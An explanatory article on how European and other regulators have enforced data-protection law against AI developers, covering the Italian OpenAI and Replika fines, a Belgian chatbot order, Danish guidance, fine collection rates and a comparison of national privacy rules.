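On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI suspended the service in Italy. The Garante lifted the order in April on condition that OpenAI made changes. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced an age check, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

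After further investigation, the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI in December 2024. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) describes it as the first GDPR fine for generative AI. The Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without first identifying a legal basis, told people too little, and failed to report the March 2023 leak or check users' ages. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

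In March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole order without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. The court relied on the GDPR's one-stop shop, under which the authority in the country of a company's main EU office leads on cross-border processing. OpenAI had no EU office when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. But in February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante made its formal accusations, Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary.

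ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court followed a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Under that opinion, if a company opens its main EU office during an investigation, the case moves to the country where the office is, unless the first authority has already made a final decision. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, argued that cases about violations that had already ended should stay in Italy. The court replied that it would then have to examine the alleged violations before it knew who had the power to judge them.

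PPC Land (2026) points out that a company can therefore shift an investigation to another country by opening an office there, although the court made no finding about OpenAI's motives. The allegations could now go to the Irish regulator. As of early December 2026, the Garante did not appear to have announced an appeal. Canadian regulators, who are not bound by such a rule, found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent.

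The Garante also fined the American company Luka €5 million over Replika, a chatbot that plays a friend, therapist or romantic partner. According to the Garante, in February 2023 Luka had identified no legal basis for processing personal data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did not check users' ages, although it said it excluded minors. The Garante blocked the app that month. When it announced the fine in May 2025, it still found the age checks deficient, and it opened a separate investigation into how Luka had trained the model. An appeal was pending then, and no outcome appears to be public.

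### An order in Belgium and a warning in Denmark

On 17 November 2026, Belgium's data protection authority published a decision about a company whose app lets users build personalised chatbots. The company trained its model on users' conversations. The authority allowed it to rely on legitimate interest to train on ordinary conversations, because users could reasonably expect this use and the company had safeguards in place. For conversations that reveal someone's health, sexuality or beliefs, the authority required explicit consent, which the company had not obtained. The company had also given users too little information.

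Belgium's data protection authority reprimanded the company behind a chatbot app and gave it four months to comply with the GDPR, according to the authority's *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*. If the company misses the deadline, it must pay €2,000 a day, or about €730,000 a year. In early December, it could still appeal.

The order is hard to follow because people mention their health in the middle of ordinary conversations. The company can ask every user for explicit consent or filter out sensitive messages. In the *REDACT* tests of detection software, even large language models missed about a quarter of the most sensitive details, so asking for consent is probably safer.

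Many organisations have reported to Datatilsynet, Denmark's data-protection authority, that employees pasted personal data into public AI tools or uploaded documents containing it. Some employees used tools their employer had banned, and others put personal data into approved tools that were not meant for it. Most of the organisations already had internal rules against this. Datatilsynet's *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026), published on 1 December, says that such rules are often not enough. The authority will now look for technical barriers and for checks such as logs of employees' AI use.

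It had also investigated the municipality of Kerteminde, which lets its staff use one AI tool but forbids them to enter personal data into it. The authority told the municipality that bans and instructions alone are generally not enough, then closed the case without further action.

### How much have companies paid?

| Company | Authority and year | Fine | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
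| Clearview | France, 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| Clearview | Greece, 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| Clearview | Italy, 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| Clearview | UK, 2022 | £7.5 million | Before the Court of Appeal |
| Clearview | Netherlands, 2024 | €30.5 million | No known payment |
| OpenAI | Italy, 2024 | €15 million | Annulled in March 2026 |
| Luka | Italy, 2025 | €5 million | Under appeal when last reported |

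None of these seven fines is known to have been paid, and a court has overturned one of them. IQVIA, the health-data company, can still contest its €7 million Italian fine.

Ireland's figures, which cover all kinds of data protection, show a similar pattern. The Data Protection Commission's *Fines* lists €4.04 billion in fines up to April 2026, of which the regulator had collected about €20 million, or 0.5 per cent. By September the total had risen to about €4.5 billion and the amount paid had barely changed, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). RTÉ puts all GDPR fines across Europe since 2018 at €7.1 billion, so whether most of that money is collected depends on Irish courts.

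Irish law explains much of the gap. A fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, and an appeal stops collection. Companies have appealed against every fine above €17 million on the list. Of the 21 fines collected, 19 came from Irish public bodies, charities, banks and smaller firms. The low collection rate therefore mostly reflects delay, although the regulator may not win its appeals. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon over targeted advertising. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

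According to PPC Land, only 1.3 per cent of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine. In 2025 Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases and issued two fines, totalling €47,000.

### Rules outside the EU

The table compares the main rules that govern companies in six other countries, with California listed separately.

| Place | What allows training on personal data | Individual rights | Regulator | Highest penalty |
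|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | One of six legal bases, usually legitimate interest | Access, correction, erasure, objection; limits on automated decisions | National authorities | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| US (federal) | Usually no legal basis needed; special rules for health care and children | Vary by sector | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for most companies | Over $50,000 per breach of an order or of certain rules |
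| California | No legal basis needed, but notice and limits on use | Access, correction, deletion; opt-out from sale | Privacy agency and attorney general | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional or involving a child |
| UK | As in the EU | As in the EU, with looser limits on automated decisions | Information Commissioner | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| China | Consent or another listed basis; no legitimate interest | Access, correction, deletion; refusal of some automated decisions | Cyberspace Administration and ministries | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover |
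| South Korea | Consent, or an interest that clearly outweighs the person's rights | Access, correction, deletion; refusal or explanation of automated decisions | Personal Information Protection Commission | 3% of turnover, rising to 10% for the worst cases under a 2026 amendment |
| India | Consent or a listed use | Access, correction, erasure, from May 2027 | Data Protection Board | 2.5 billion rupees |
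| Brazil | Consent, legitimate interest or another listed basis | Access, correction, deletion; review of automated decisions | National Data Protection Agency | 2% of Brazilian revenue, up to 50 million reais per violation |

**The United States** has no general federal privacy law. The FTC can act against companies that break their privacy promises, and has made some delete their models. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek penalties under more specific laws. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over claims that it had kept children's Alexa voice recordings even after parents asked it to delete them.

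Federal health-privacy rules would protect the patient's messages to her clinic but not her forum post or, usually, what she tells a general chatbot. They would also let the clinic share de-identified messages without asking her. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) describes two ways to de-identify them. The clinic can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including every date more exact than a year, as long as it does not actually know that the rest could identify someone. Or it can have a statistical expert document that the risk of identification is very small. The first method's requirements are easier to meet than the EU test, which also considers what other people could find out.

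**California** recognises that an AI system can contain personal information if it can output that information, which makes the Hamburg authority's argument that language models store none hard to sustain there. But the state's law generally does not cover information that people have made public themselves, so a developer could probably use the patient's forum post. California's rules on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, but companies have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They cover decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs and health care in which software replaces human judgment. A company will have to give notice, explain the decision on request, and offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person. Human judgment requires someone who understands the output, examines it and can change the result, so an employee who merely signs what the software produces doesn't meet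 the standard.

**The United Kingdom** has loosened its version of the GDPR. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data-protection provisions took effect in February 2026, companies may let software make most decisions that significantly affect people. They must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human review. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on special category data. For example, a bank can use software to reject a loan application on the basis of legitimate interest, but an insurer that used health records would need explicit consent or specific legal authority. The Act did not create a new legal basis for training AI.

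**China** lets companies use personal information that is already public, within reasonable limits, unless the person refuses, but generally requires separate consent for sensitive information such as health data. Its rules for generative AI also require training data to come from lawful sources. Many public chatbots must pass a security assessment and be registered before launch, which lets the government block them. The government also uses this process to enforce censorship. Because the regulator is part of the state, it offers people little protection against government surveillance.

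**South Korea** acted early against training AI on private messages. In 2021 its regulator fined the start-up Scatter Lab about 103 million won, then roughly $90,000. The company had trained its chatbot Lee Luda on messages that some 600,000 people had uploaded to its relationship apps. The users' partners and friends had written many of those messages without knowing about the apps.

**India** has a data-protection law that is mostly not yet in force. Under rules published in November 2025, companies' main duties begin in May 2027. The law will not cover personal data that people publish about themselves, so it would exempt the patient's post about her own medication, but not her remark about her mother, because her mother did not publish it herself.

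**Brazil** has one of the lowest maximum fines in the table, but in July 2024 its regulator ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, with a penalty of 50,000 reais (about €8,000) for each day it failed to comply. Meta complied, and the regulator lifted the order at the end of August after the company promised clearer notices and an easier way to object.

### Does enforcement change what companies do?

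The fines give critics plenty of evidence that enforcement doesn't work. Clearview still holds the photographs it was fined over, and Luka's age checks were still deficient two years after Italy's regulator, the Garante, blocked its app. Cases can also take so long that the product changes before anyone rules on it. The EU's General Court ruled in January 2025 that the Irish regulator should have investigated part of a complaint about Meta filed in May 2018, PPC Land reports. No EU authority other than the Garante has issued a final decision on the launch of ChatGPT, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

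The same article argues that regulators have achieved more by intervening than by issuing fines. In June 2024 the Irish regulator persuaded Meta to pause AI training on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed nearly a year later with clearer notices, a better objection form, and measures to remove identifiers and filter the model's answers. In August 2024 the regulator asked Ireland's High Court to stop X from using EU users' public posts to train its chatbot Grok, and within weeks X agreed to stop. In December 2026 several companies dropped plans to train on private messages that AI agents can read.

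The evidence that regulators caused these changes is strongest for OpenAI in 2023. The company was shut out of Italy when it made its changes, and the Garante had made them a condition of its return. The evidence is weaker for the voluntary pre-launch product reviews that Ireland's Data Protection Commission calls a "quasi-regulatory sandbox". Woollacott reports the commission's claim that it secured significant improvements, but the commission is judging its own work, and outsiders cannot compare the original plans with the finished products.

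Agreements can also be narrow. X's agreement covered posts from about three months of 2024, and in April 2025 the Irish regulator opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok.

The interventions that got quick results threatened a company's access to users or its launch date. Brazil's daily penalty was trivial for Meta, but Meta wanted to offer its AI products there. South Korea used similar pressure on DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company that had sent users' prompts to another firm without their consent. New downloads stopped in February 2025 and resumed in April, after DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy. Italy also blocked DeepSeek in early 2025, but the company argued that European law did not apply to it, and the ban was still in place in March 2026. Blocking a service protects potential users, but not people whose data the company has already scraped.

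Companies can face large payments where people or state governments can sue them in their home country. Meta paid $650 million to settle claims under the Illinois biometric law over face recognition on Facebook, and in 2024 agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over the same feature, which Facebook had switched off in 2021. Illinois law makes such cases worth bringing because it sets damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, so people don't have to prove a financial loss. Few other privacy laws do this, and someone whose chats a company has used for training would usually struggle to put a dollar value on the harm.

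Other companies also learn less from private agreements with regulators than from formal decisions. A start-up that trains on its users' chats can learn from the Belgian order that it needs explicit consent for the sensitive ones. It can learn less from the Data Protection Commission's December statement on AI agents, which names no companies or GDPR articles.
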